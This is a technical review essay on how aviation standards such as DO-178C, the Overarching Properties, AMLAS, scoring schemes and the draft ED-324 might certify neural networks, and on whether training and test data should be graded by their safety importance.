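A camera on a taxiing aircraft films the signs beside runways and taxiways, and a neural network finds them. In the level D version, the system reads each sign aloud to the pilots, who can still see it. A level C version would warn pilots who were about to pass a "do not enter" sign, and would brake the aircraft if they did not react. On an aircraft that taxied itself, the detector would need level B or A.

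The group found no public collection of such images, so it made 500 in a flight simulator and added about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. DO-178C has 11 development and verification objectives at level D. The group set aside three, such as loading the program onto the aircraft's computer, because machine learning changes little about them. It met the other eight by familiar methods. Colleagues reviewed the written requirements and the training images, and the developers sorted the test images into folders named after the requirement each one tests. The network found more than 99% of the signs in the test images, above the group's arbitrary target of 95%.

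This is good evidence that a network can satisfy the level D objectives, but weak evidence about how often it would fail. The main test set had about 200 images. Even a perfect result on 200 independent images would rule out only failure rates above 1.5%, while the level D limit is roughly 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. The group also kept enlarging the data and retraining until the network passed, so the test images effectively became validation data. None of the 11 objectives forbids this, because they were written for conventional programs, which do not learn from their tests.

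### Two networks at level D to make one system at level C

At level C, DO-178C adds objectives for low-level requirements and structural coverage that learned software has difficulty meeting. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues deal with this by adding a second network. Each network needs only level D, and a monitor compares their answers. If the answers differ on the sign's type or position, the monitor marks the output as invalid.

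The comparison is useful only if the networks make different mistakes, so the group made them as different as it could. One has 19 layers and runs in MATLAB, and the other has 50 and runs in Python. Different people developed them and trained them on images from different flight simulators. An error in one data set can then show up as a disagreement between the networks, as it could between the runway camera and the radar.

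Suppose each network misses 1 sign in 100, independently of the other. With one network, the pilots would get no warning of these misses. With two, both networks miss the same sign only once in 10,000 signs. However, exactly one of them misses about 2 signs in 100, and the monitor then blocks the other's correct answer as well. Adding the second network therefore makes undetected misses much rarer but makes the system unavailable more often.

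The group measured agreement between the two networks by dividing the area their boxes share by the total area the boxes cover. The monitor accepted any score above 0.32, a threshold the group chose so that the system would be available more than 95% of the time. Two boxes of the same size would pass even if one were half a box-width to the side of the other, because they would score 0.33. The published standard deviation of the scores, 0.54, is an error, because values between 0 and 1 with the published average of 0.66 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.47.

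The group examined 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. It met 14 directly. For the four on testing the executable code, it tested the trained network instead. It justified the other five, which include tracing the low-level requirements and measuring structural coverage, by the two-network design, in which the second network substitutes for evidence that nobody can produce.

Certifiers may not accept that exchange. EASA does not yet let designers lower a learned component's level in this way. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, also doubt whether the exchange carries over from conventional systems, because nobody has proved that redundant networks stay independent. For instance, both simulators might draw fog too thinly.

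The group also wrote requirements for the data in this design. The requirements cover three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three bands each for distance, camera height and sideways position. A tool called DataTrace links each image to the requirements it meets and charts how many images meet each one. A developer could record a data safety assurance level (DSAL) beside each requirement in the same tool.

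The requirements are weak, however. Each requires only images with a certain value, so four well-chosen images could satisfy the whole list. The requirements also cover only distances of 10 to 16 metres, although the detector is supposed to recognise any sign within 75 metres. A second network would not reveal that gap if its developers worked from the same list.

### Three claims instead of a checklist

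DO-178C lists objectives that developers must meet. The Overarching Properties, which NASA and the FAA have been developing as an alternative, consist of three claims that a developer must support with evidence:

- **Intent:** the behaviour that the developers have defined is correct and complete compared with the behaviour that people want.
- **Correctness:** the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
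- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect.

The developer chooses how to support the claims. For conventional code, structural coverage can help support innocuity because it reveals code that no requirement calls for. The developer of a neural network could propose other evidence. This freedom is the best argument for the properties, since they do not depend on anyone being able to read the software.

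GE researchers tried the properties in a project for the FAA, described in *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023). They began with a level D system, a battery that keeps an aircraft's data recorder running for several minutes after normal power fails. Two small networks estimate the battery's charge and health so that it needs maintenance less often.

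The researchers broke each claim into premises, simpler statements that a reviewer can check against evidence. Two premises concern the data used to develop the network. One is that these data contain no malicious or incorrect examples, and the other is that the developers trained the network on the intended data. Paul and colleagues drop both at level D. They compare development data to low-level requirements, which DO-178C does not make developers review at level D. But at every level they require a review of the data used to qualify the finished software, to check that the data represent the conditions the software will meet.

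Of the methods compared here, GE's comes closest to grading data sets, because it treats test data more strictly than training data in the same system. It conflicts with the runway-sign study, in which colleagues reviewed the training images at level D. The two differ because the runway-sign group counted training data as part of the high-level requirements, which developers must review at level D, while GE compared them to low-level requirements.

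Unlike either label, a DSAL depends on how much harm an error in the data could do, so it would be a better basis for deciding whether to review the training data. A light review might well be enough for an estimate of a backup battery's charge.

Paul and colleagues did not produce all the evidence their argument needs. They trained the charge network on data from one battery and tested it on three others, a small sample of the batteries that aircraft might carry. They also concede that their premise that the test data are representative may be impossible to guarantee when conditions vary continuously, as temperature does.

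### From level D to level A

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) then applied the properties to a much more dangerous function, steering an aircraft to the centre line of the runway after touchdown. In their hypothetical system, three cameras each feed a network that estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is pointing. A flight management system combines the three estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

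To establish innocuity, a developer would ideally identify every part of the network that no requirement calls for and show that it is harmless, but nobody can divide a network up that way. Paul and colleagues instead ask the developer to list every way the network could contribute to a hazard and to write a requirement that deals with each one, either for the network or for the equipment that uses its output. For example, the flight management system must announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. This requirement would not help if darkness led all three networks to make the same mistake.

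The network they used performs worse in the dark. Other researchers had trained it on 179,327 images of one simulated runway. Although the images were divided almost equally between morning, afternoon, overcast and night, the network's average squared error was 15.7 on night images, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the other conditions. An assessor grading these images by importance would probably rank the night images highest, but the general premises do not require treating them separately.

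They could accommodate it, though. One example requirement is that the training data must include every known non-adversarial variation in the input that could affect the output. The developers trace this requirement to a catastrophic hazard, misleading steering information, so they could grade the data based on that hazard. As written, the requirement is too broad to check, but Paul and colleagues exclude the requirement's quality from their study.

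They do not claim to have shown that such a system is safe enough for level A. Their open questions include how to test whether data are representative in complex conditions and how to calculate a network's probability of failure. The properties show where those problems fit in the argument but do not solve them.

### Both methods on the same system

Luettig and colleagues offer a more direct comparison because they applied both the Overarching Properties and EASA's concept paper to ADIMA, a system they had built. ADIMA recognises a device plugged into an aircraft computer by how its voltage varies with current. The prototype identifies coloured LEDs, and would need assurance level D for cabin lighting and level A for emergency lighting.

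The data consisted of 1,600 curves, from 20 LEDs of each of four colours, measured 20 times each. The classifier identified every LED in the training and validation data correctly. It misclassified every motor and empty socket, mostly with complete confidence, because its only possible outputs were LED colours. A second network, which measures how unfamiliar an input is, flagged the motors and empty sockets. But in the temperature tests, a different type of green LED behaved so much like a blue one that both networks accepted it as blue, an error that perfect labels on the original 80 LEDs could not have prevented.

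The team did not cover 13 of EASA's objectives, seven of which do not apply at level D. Some of the rest require plans that were outside the project. Luettig and colleagues say they lack a reliable method for DM-08, EASA's final check on the data. They also found that EASA's objectives change little from level D to level A and are identical at levels A and B. DSALs have a similar weakness at the top of their scale.

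The team wrote an Overarching Properties argument for the level A version and marked its defeaters, which are unresolved reasons to doubt a claim. Most of the defeaters concern data. Nobody can be sure that the list of operating conditions is complete, that the developers have thought of every unfamiliar device, or that there is enough test data.

EASA's list was therefore better for finding unfinished work, while the argument was better for finding claims that nobody yet knows how to support. But the argument makes certification more complex, because a developer who proposes a new method must persuade the authority to accept it.

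### A safety case

A safety case also rests on a structured argument, but the developer chooses the main claim to suit the system. AMLAS divides the work into six stages:

1. Define the learned component's role in the safety of the whole system.
2. Derive safety requirements for that component.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it against the safety requirements.
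6. Deploy it in the wider system.

Each stage has a template that links a claim to its context and evidence, and the six completed arguments together form the safety case. As in the stop-sign example, an assessor can trace each data requirement back to the danger it is meant to address.

This makes AMLAS the easiest of the methods to combine with graded data. Developers already have to justify their data requirements, so they could use a DSAL to explain why they checked the fog images more thoroughly. But they can't use the templates to determine how much checking is enough. Assessors might also miss thin evidence when the argument is persuasive, so they need to examine both.

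*Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) compared AMLAS with the practice of two healthcare manufacturers. One makes software that helps radiologists decide which women to recall after breast screening. The other makes software that predicts which patients are most likely to need unplanned care. Each company took part in three one-hour workshops.

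Both companies accepted the idea of starting from the safety of the whole system, and they already kept separate data for training and evaluation. But neither explicitly derived the model's requirements from an assessment of the whole system, and both relied mainly on performance scores instead. The second company, for example, wanted an "area under the curve" above 0.80. This score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who needs unplanned care above one who does not. At 0.80, the model still ranks one pair in five in the wrong order, and the score does not depend on what happens to the patients it misses.

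The data stage had a similar gap. Both companies used records from partner healthcare organisations, which may omit people who never attend an appointment. Laher and colleagues say the companies still need explicit requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of their data. The participants also could not agree on where AMLAS should cover changes in patient data over time.

The reviewers found AMLAS useful for healthcare, although manufacturers would need extra guidance. The reviewers included staff from both companies and from York, so their conclusion is not independent. The companies discussed the method but did not complete a safety case, so the review is better evidence that AMLAS is understandable than that it makes products safer.

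### A certification score

Some developers want to update a network often, and repeating every review by hand would be slow and inconsistent. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes automating many of the checks and combining the results with people's judgements in one score.

They first classify the system by its criticality, its autonomy and the complexity of its model. They then score each activity, such as checking the data set or testing robustness. The activities belong to four processes: development, verification and validation, quality assurance, and configuration management. Two weighted sums produce the final score:

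process score = sum of (activity weight × activity score)

final score = sum of (process weight × process score)

A final score of 90 or more out of 100 counts as "optimal assurance", 80 to 90 as "strong", 70 to 80 as "moderate", 60 to 70 as "limited", and anything lower as "insufficient". The weights depend on the system's classification and on factors such as an activity's effect on performance. They apply to activities and processes, not to individual data sets.

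Sridhar and colleagues tried the method on a level D system that recognises military and civilian vehicles from a surveillance aircraft. Some images had no record of the lighting or weather, which lowered the data set's score, but they treated this as tolerable at level D. The method also drew attention to problems that an accuracy test could miss, such as operators struggling to interpret the system's decisions in fast-changing situations.

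Adding up the scores lets high ones offset a failure. Suppose data checks count for 10% of the final score. If the data set scored zero and everything else scored 95, the system would get 85.5, or "strong assurance". DO-178C does not let a developer make up for a missed objective by doing better on another. A certifier using the score would need to set a minimum for each important activity.

DSALs could in principle serve as weights inside the data check. Suppose the fog images score 30, the clear-weather images score 95, and fog makes up 1% of the images. Averaging by the number of images gives 94. Weighting the fog set by a DSAL of 4 and the clear-weather set by a DSAL of 2 gives 52, which reveals the problem with the fog images. But DSALs are ranks, so level 4 does not mean twice as important as level 2. The final score would also fall by only about four points, because the data check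 still counts for 10% of it.

### Which methods compete with data grading?

| Method | Reliance on data evidence | Where a grade could enter | Furthest trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, one network | High, through reviewed training images and tests | Reviews of data and data requirements | Level D, for a hypothetical system |
| DO-178C, two networks | Moderate, because the design replaces some evidence | Requirements linked to each image | Level C, with five objectives resting on the design |
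| Overarching Properties | High, especially for test data | Premises about data, and data requirements traced to hazards | Level D argument with some evidence missing; level A arguments with open questions |
| AMLAS | High, with one stage devoted to data | The justification for the data requirements | Review by two manufacturers, with no aviation level |
| Certification score | Variable, depending on the weights | Weights within the data check | Level D |

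Most of these methods can work alongside data grading. The Overarching Properties and AMLAS organise an argument, and graded data can supply part of its evidence. They can also work with each other and with existing standards. Paul and colleagues use the Overarching Properties only for the networks and conventional standards for the rest of the aircraft. They also redrew their level D argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which AMLAS uses.

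The two-network design competes with the data-based approach when a developer uses it to avoid providing stronger evidence about data. If the authority accepts two level D networks as a level C system, the developer has less reason to pay for another winter of fog images. SCSC's order, in which the developer settles the design first and then grades the data again, is safer.

Two earlier positions compete more directly with this approach. Durand and colleagues would trace only the finished model and its test set, which would leave little reason to grade training data. Goodloe would limit learned software to functions that engineers can specify precisely, which is safer where possible but excludes most functions that rely on cameras.

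### Applications first or standards first

Luettig and colleagues describe the FAA's strategy as bottom-up because the agency works with individual applicants to gain experience before it writes general guidance. The Overarching Properties suit this strategy because each applicant can propose its own evidence. EASA instead publishes objectives first, starting with less critical and less autonomous systems, and refines them as developers use them.

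A developer that wanted to grade the runway camera's five data sets would therefore face different risks in the United States and Europe. In the United States, it could propose the method for that one product, but might spend a year collecting and checking images before learning that the FAA would not accept the grades. In Europe, it would know the objectives in advance, but could use grades only to decide where to exceed them. It might also find that there is no reliable way yet to meet an objective, as the ADIMA team did with DM-08.

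Luettig and colleagues describe certifying learned software for aviation as a chicken-and-egg problem. Aviation standards normally record practices that have worked, but a learned system needs certification before it can gain flight experience. Standards also take years to write, so machine learning may have changed by the time they appear.

The two sides do work together on the industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, the joint committee includes people from industry, universities and the authorities. The committee produced a gap analysis in 2021 and a taxonomy in December 2024.

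## What would a new standard built on data need to contain?

The joint committee is still drafting ED-324/ARP6983, but the request for such a standard dates from 1996, when Bedford, Morgan and Austin listed 18 things that a standard for neural networks in safety-critical systems should specify. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore and Banks, 2019) reproduces the list. Only one entry, on how developers ensure that the training data adequately represent the system's high-level goals, deals directly with the content of the data. Others concern the permitted types of network, the staff's knowledge of neural networks and the conduct of hazard studies. One would have the verification team investigate the network's behaviour over every possible input, which is impossible when the input comes from a camera.

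Alexander and colleagues, writing for an SCSC working group on autonomous systems, set four objectives for data. Developers must acquire and control the data appropriately, keep errors out of pre-processing, ensure that the data capture the required behaviour, and guard against distribution shift, in which the inputs in service differ from the development data. The first edition had no levels of criticality, which the group acknowledged as a gap.

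The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) added an example with two levels, "Basic" and "Very High". It lists 22 activities for the four data objectives, seven of which apply at the Basic level. Those seven don't include checking that the data cover rare but important events, so the developer of a Basic runway camera could skip checking that the data include fog. The group says it has less confidence in this list than in the objectives. The levels apply to whole learned components, not to separate data sets.

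*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by a French-led group of aerospace, rail and car engineers, sets out 31 open questions under seven headings. One is whether training, validation and test data must all be representative, and the group could not agree on an answer. Requiring it only of the test set would be simpler, because that set is used to demonstrate compliance. But developers might then discover late that their training data are weak, and the certifier would lose one layer of checking.

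A standard could settle this by setting different requirements for training and test data, as AMLAS does. Training data would need enough examples of every condition, whatever the proportions. Test data would need to come with a reliable figure for how often each condition occurs in service, so that developers could weight the results.

### The draft aviation standard

SAE International's 2021 gap analysis outlined what an aviation standard would require, but the standard, ED-324, has taken much longer. A first ballot of SAE members ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE invited more between 1 August and mid-September (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), when the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. No announcement of its publication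 had appeared by early December. The supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027, so the first users may have to work without them.

The draft's main new idea is the "ML constituent". When SAE International and EUROCAE presented the seventh draft in August 2025, they defined a constituent as one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Assessors treat all of this as a single entity. The Air Current places the constituent between the system and the "item", aviation's word for a single piece of software or hardware. For the runway camera, the constituent would contain the network, the code that resizes each image, and the code that turns the network's output into an obstacle's position.

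Engineers can use this extra level to state requirements that they cannot break down further. For example, they can require the constituent to find 99% of obstacles in fog and test it against that figure without writing low-level requirements for the network inside.

Development follows the same W shape as in EASA's guidance. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for running neural networks, describes the first V as design and validation and the second as implementation and verification on the target hardware. The second V relies heavily on DO-178C and on DO-254, its counterpart for electronic hardware.

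Airbus Helicopters and the French research agency ONERA have tried the draft on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off, since no on-board sensor measures it. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) assume in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* that the network needs level C. The network takes 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 moments half a second apart.

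The first V includes managing the data and defining the operational design domain. It also produces data processing requirements, which apply to both the training data and the on-board inputs, since the two must be prepared in the same way. Suppose the developers train the network on altitudes scaled so that 0 to 6,000 metres becomes 0 to 1, but the on-board software scales 0 to 5,000 metres instead. At 3,000 metres the network receives 0.6 instead of 0.5 and behaves as if the helicopter were at 3,600 metres. Reviewing the training images or recordings would not reveal this fault, so a data-based standard has to cover the processing as well as the data.

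The standard's first issue applies only to supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, and to aircraft items no more critical than level C. It excludes information security and human factors, and a later issue should cover reinforcement learning. The committee scales the objectives and required documents to the system's effect on safety, so grading individual data sets would add to the draft's approach.

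### Conditions, data sets and grades

A data-based standard has to start by defining the operating domain, because every later check compares the data with that domain. Valot and colleagues define it by a range for each flight parameter. They allow developers to narrow the ranges where data are sparse or the model performs badly, and they require the constituent to mark its output as invalid when an input falls outside the domain.

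Range checks can miss unfamiliar inputs, because each of the 14 readings can be within its range while the combination is new to the network. Rules can exclude the combinations that engineers know about. For the rest, Valot and colleagues add a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs, but ED-324 does not cover it because it learns without labels. Range checks are also harder to apply to a camera, because fog is not a separate input as altitude is. The standard would have to require another way to measure visibility, or evidence that the network's developers can infer it reliably from the image.

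Next, the developer needs an inventory of the data sets, with an owner and an origin for each. The Safety Critical Systems Club's data safety guidance covers both. The club's objectives for autonomous systems add a documented process for collecting the data, a record of conditions such as the weather, and protection against accidental or unauthorised changes.

The inventory also needs a rule on what counts as one data set. If a developer lists 1,000 foggy images together with 99,000 clear ones, the collection gets one grade, and the developer can meet a requirement to check labels at random while checking very few of the foggy images. A standard should require developers to split a collection wherever its parts would receive different grades.

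The data safety assurance level (DSAL) is the obvious choice for grading data, but an aviation standard would need a rule for combining it with the item's level. The safest rule would treat the item's level as a minimum for all its data and use the DSAL only to add requirements. The developer of a level C camera could then do more for the fog images while still meeting level C for the clear ones.

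### Requirements, labels and separate test data

AMLAS lists the kinds of data requirement (relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance) but does not set thresholds for them. Delseny and colleagues suggest treating data collection as a sampling problem, in which the developer sets quality objectives, prepares a sampling plan and evaluates the plan. In stratified sampling, for example, the developer divides the operating domain into groups such as fog, snow and clear weather, then samples at random within each.

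They point to a method from ecology for deciding when to stop collecting data. Biologists who survey a forest plot the number of species found against the effort spent, and stop when the curve flattens. The developer of the runway software could do the same with kinds of obstacle. The chance that the next image shows a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of images, a standard formula called the Good-Turing estimate. If five kinds have appeared only once in 10,000 independent images, the chance is about 1 in 2,000. At 400 approaches a week, with one image from each, a new kind of obstacle would appear about every five weeks.

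Such a figure is more useful to a certifier than a statement that the data are "sufficiently complete", although it applies only to conditions like those sampled. Delseny and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove that a set of images from an open environment is representative, but they think some unrepresentative sets can be detected. A standard should therefore specify checks that a data set can fail instead of requiring proof that it is representative.

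A new standard needs to set a maximum error rate for labels. EASA already expects labels to meet the data requirements, and the Safety Critical Systems Club recommends looking for samples that people have probably labelled wrongly, but none of the club's 22 activities sets an acceptable error rate. The rule of 3/*n* converts a chosen rate into a number of labels to check, so a standard could set the rate for each grade and let the developer calculate the number.

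Existing texts disagree on how separate test data must be. The 2019 objectives call verification data "separate". The 2022 edition calls them "separate, possibly overlapping", and in its illustration only the Very High level includes an independent data set for measuring performance. EASA wants separate sets even at level D, which is the better rule.

The standard should define separation between data sets by flight and by simulator, because separate files can still contain neighbouring frames from one video. It should also limit how often developers may use the same test set. If a network that is not good enough has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and a developer tries 14 such networks with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. A log of every use would let the certifier see how many attempts the developer made before a network passed.

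### Tools and training

The Safety Critical Systems Club compares software that prepares training data to a compiler or code generator, which can introduce errors into the finished product. Aviation already has qualification levels for such tools, and the comparison also fits software that labels images or simulates fog.

Qualifying a simulator shows that it works as its makers specified, but not that simulated fog affects a network in the same way as real fog. Delseny and colleagues list 31 open questions, one of which is how much credit a developer should get for simulated tests. A standard could require developers to repeat a sample of the simulated approaches with a real aircraft. If the network misses 2% of obstacles in simulated fog and 6% in matching real fog, the certifier should not accept the simulated figure.

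Controls on training are another gap. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that EASA has developers identify the hardware and software they use for training, and qualify both if they want certification credit for the training process. EASA prefers developers to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to concentrate on the fixed model that will fly.

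That preference is sensible at level D, where tests can provide most of the evidence. At level C, where data evidence has to support more of the argument, the standard needs to address underspecification, because networks trained on identical data can behave differently in fog. It could require developers to train several copies from different random seeds, report the spread of their results in each condition, and, before opening the final test set, choose the copy that will fly.

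The trained network must also work correctly once it is moved to the aircraft's computer. Valot and colleagues require the on-board version's output to match the trained version's bit for bit. This is the strictest possible rule, and it is easier to meet for a small network than for a large one that developers have to compress.

### What replaces code coverage, and how much testing is enough?

Counting lines of code tells the certifier little about a network, and Delseny and colleagues also reject counting weights, because behaviour depends on the combined effect of all of them. They want a measure of coverage based on data, together with an efficient way to choose tests. The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests several areas that the tests should cover:

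- the inputs that the component should meet in operation
- every input that it could theoretically accept
- the inputs it would receive if something else in the system failed
- the inputs that an attacker might create
- the activity inside the model, such as which neurons respond

Only the first applies at the Basic level. For a runway camera, "every input that it could theoretically accept" means an enormous number of images, so a usable standard would have to define suitable coverage of them.

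In conventional software, structural coverage can also reveal behaviour that nobody asked for, which a table of tested weather conditions cannot do. Delseny and colleagues list how to detect behaviour introduced during training as an open question. A data-based standard would have to leave that question open too, or rely on monitors and the aircraft's design to limit the damage.

Acceptance tests need thresholds, and the helicopter study gives examples. Valot and colleagues require the average error to be below 3% of the maximum take-off weight, and the estimates to explain more than 80% of the variation in true weight. They also require 99% confidence that the figures for the whole operating domain are within 5% of those measured on the test set. If the standard deviation of the errors is about equal to their mean, this takes (2.576/0.05)², or about 2,650, independent take-offs.

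An estimator can meet these precise requirements and still occasionally be badly wrong. Suppose the maximum weight is 10 tonnes and an estimator is wrong by 200 kg on 95% of take-offs and by 2 tonnes on the other 5%. Its average error is 290 kg, just under the 300 kg limit. If true weights have a standard deviation of 1.2 tonnes, it explains 83% of the variation. It would pass both tests, even though its error on one take-off in 20 is a fifth of the maximum weight. A safety standard should therefore limit large errors as well as the average error, and require a separate result for each important condition.

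Delseny and colleagues also ask when developers can stop testing, and whether the answer depends on the problem or on the size of the model. Under the 3/*n* rule, the number of tests needed for a finished model with a fresh test set depends on the failure rate to be ruled out, so a network with a million weights needs no more tests than one with a thousand. The size of the model matters when developers decide how much training data to collect.

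### After the network enters service

Developers will want to retrain their networks, so a standard should list which evidence they can keep after retraining and which they must produce again. Valot and colleagues store the network's weights as a parameter data item, the DO-178C category that Dmitriev and colleagues rejected as unworkable for weights. This lets developers replace the weights without producing new evidence for the code, but test results for the old weights do not apply to the new ones.

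For the new tests, Alexander and colleagues suggest a fixed collection of situations with a minimum level of performance in each. An update that improves average performance but falls below the minimum in fog would fail. They admit that rare situations are harder to protect because the collection may not include them. They also point out that people need to keep up with the system, since several small updates, each harmless, could together change a warning system enough that pilots need new training.

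In service, the operator has to notice when conditions move away from the data. The Safety Critical Systems Club's illustration includes detecting a shift across many inputs at the Basic level and in a single input at the Very High level. The group warns against comparing operation with the training set, because developers often add rare cases to it. If fog makes up 9% of the training images but 1% of approaches, a monitor that made this comparison would raise an alarm in an ordinary week. The monitor should instead compare operation with the frequencies the developer expected in service.

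Detecting a shift is useful only if someone is required to act on it. The FAA's 72-hour deadline for reporting errors in navigation databases could also apply to errors found in training labels, and a further rule could specify when to restrict the operating domain while the developer retrains the model.

### Data that somebody else collected

The proposals are least detailed on bought-in data and pretrained networks. For bought-in data, the Safety Critical Systems Club recommends checksums to confirm that the files are authentic, checks for deliberately corrupted samples, and care over terms with several meanings, such as "speed", which one supplier might measure over the ground and another through the air. For a pretrained network, the developer should discuss in the safety argument what the network is and whether it could contain hidden unwanted behaviour.

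A checksum would not reveal errors or corruption already in the seller's data, and the developer of the runway camera cannot inspect the photographs used to pretrain its network.

A standard has three realistic options for handling pretrained networks. It could ban them above a certain grade, which would be a clear rule but would deny developers a technique that often improves performance. It could ignore pretraining and judge only the finished network, which would miss any behaviour that the tests do not trigger. Or it could allow pretraining on condition that the developer also trains a network from a different starting point and investigates where the two disagree. The third option is the most informative, although the public collections used to pretrain the two networks may share photographs and therefore faults.

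### An illustrative set of objectives

The table below illustrates how grades could change the work. No standards body has proposed it, and nobody has tested its numbers. It follows the Safety Critical Systems Club's principle that a lower level should reduce the effort spent on an objective without removing the objective. Grouping the DSALs as 0–1, 2–3 and 4 puts the ordinary and rare-weather images in different groups for both the single-seat aircraft and the airliner.

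| Illustrative objective | Low (DSAL 0–1) | Medium (DSAL 2–3) | High (DSAL 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the origin | Owner and source of the data set | Also every processed version | Also place, time and weather for each image |
| Cover the operating domain | Every listed condition | Every possible pair of conditions | Also the combinations that experts consider dangerous, with a minimum number of images for each |
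| Check the labels | 100 random labels without an error | 300 random labels without an error | Two people label every image and a third settles disagreements |
| Keep test data separate | No shared images | No shared flights | No shared flights or simulators, and another team collects the test images |
| Control the tools | Record versions and settings | Check a sample of each tool's output | Qualify the tool or check all its output |
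| Review the effect after training | Report the overall error | Report the error in each condition | Also retrain without the data set and explain the result |

Suppose the runway developer has 100,000 ordinary images at medium grade and 2,000 rare-weather images at high grade. For the ordinary images, reviewers check 300 labels. If they find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For the rare-weather images, a second person labels all 2,000. If the two people disagree on one image in ten, a third person settles the 200 disagreements. The rare-weather set gets 2,200 extra judgements, about seven times as many as the ordinary set, although it is a fiftieth of the size.

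The last row makes a similar difference. After training, the developer reports how the network performs in each kind of clear-weather scene and also trains a second network without any rare-weather images. If the second network does as well in fog as the first, the developer has to find out why.

If the camera were a level C item, all of this would be in addition to the objectives for that level. The table has an obvious weakness. A developer can meet every entry for the rare-weather images even if two labellers both overlook a deer in thick fog.

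### A new foundation or a supplement?

RTCA has already published supplements to DO-178C for techniques such as model-based development and formal methods. These supplements add to or change its objectives and leave the rest in place. Some engineers would treat machine learning the same way, while others think it needs its own standard.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's principles allow new approaches only where existing methods are clearly insufficient. Collins Aerospace tested this with a level D function that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, using a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins described the network and its operating domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA approved an issue paper, which records how one applicant will show compliance.

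The existing framework succeeds here, but the case is easy because the conventional algorithm can presumably supply the right altitude for any input, which gives Collins something close to a complete specification. No algorithm can supply the right answer for every input when the task is to detect debris on a runway.

EASA argues that machine learning moves the main source of errors from design to learning, so assurance needs a new foundation that focuses on learning. A supplement would have to replace the objectives on low-level requirements, traceability and structural coverage, which are central to DO-178C. But the study of two runway-sign networks suggests that much of the standard would remain. The networks' developers examined 23 of the objectives that apply at level C but not at level D, and only five depended on having a second network.

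ED-324 is a compromise between these positions. It is a new standard for the ML constituent, with the established system standards above it and DO-178C and DO-254 below. The committee says this leaves the existing standards undisturbed. But Valot and colleagues found it unclear how to connect the constituent's requirements to the high-level requirements that DO-178C starts from, and treated the two as the same. A requirement such as "average error below 3%" then enters a process designed for requirements that a program either meets or fails in each test. One wrong weight estimate would be an error in conventional software, but here the permitted average may allow for it.

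Picard and colleagues proposed a separate standard for data, which would fit this arrangement better than another supplement to DO-178C. Aviation already has a separate document for tool qualification that other standards can refer to, and carmakers and medical companies need the same rules for labels, separation and origins as aircraft makers. Each industry's own safety assessment would still have to supply the hazards and levels, because a data set's importance to safety depends on what it is used for.

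Such a standard would also need to limit how much assurance good data alone can justify. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* cites a 2025 argument by Bloomfield and Rushby that where engineers can provide only weak assurance for a component, the surrounding system should compensate, for instance with a strongly assured guard that checks the component while it runs. A data standard should therefore specify the level at which developers' evidence is no longer enough on its own, and require them to go back to the aircraft's designers when they reach it.
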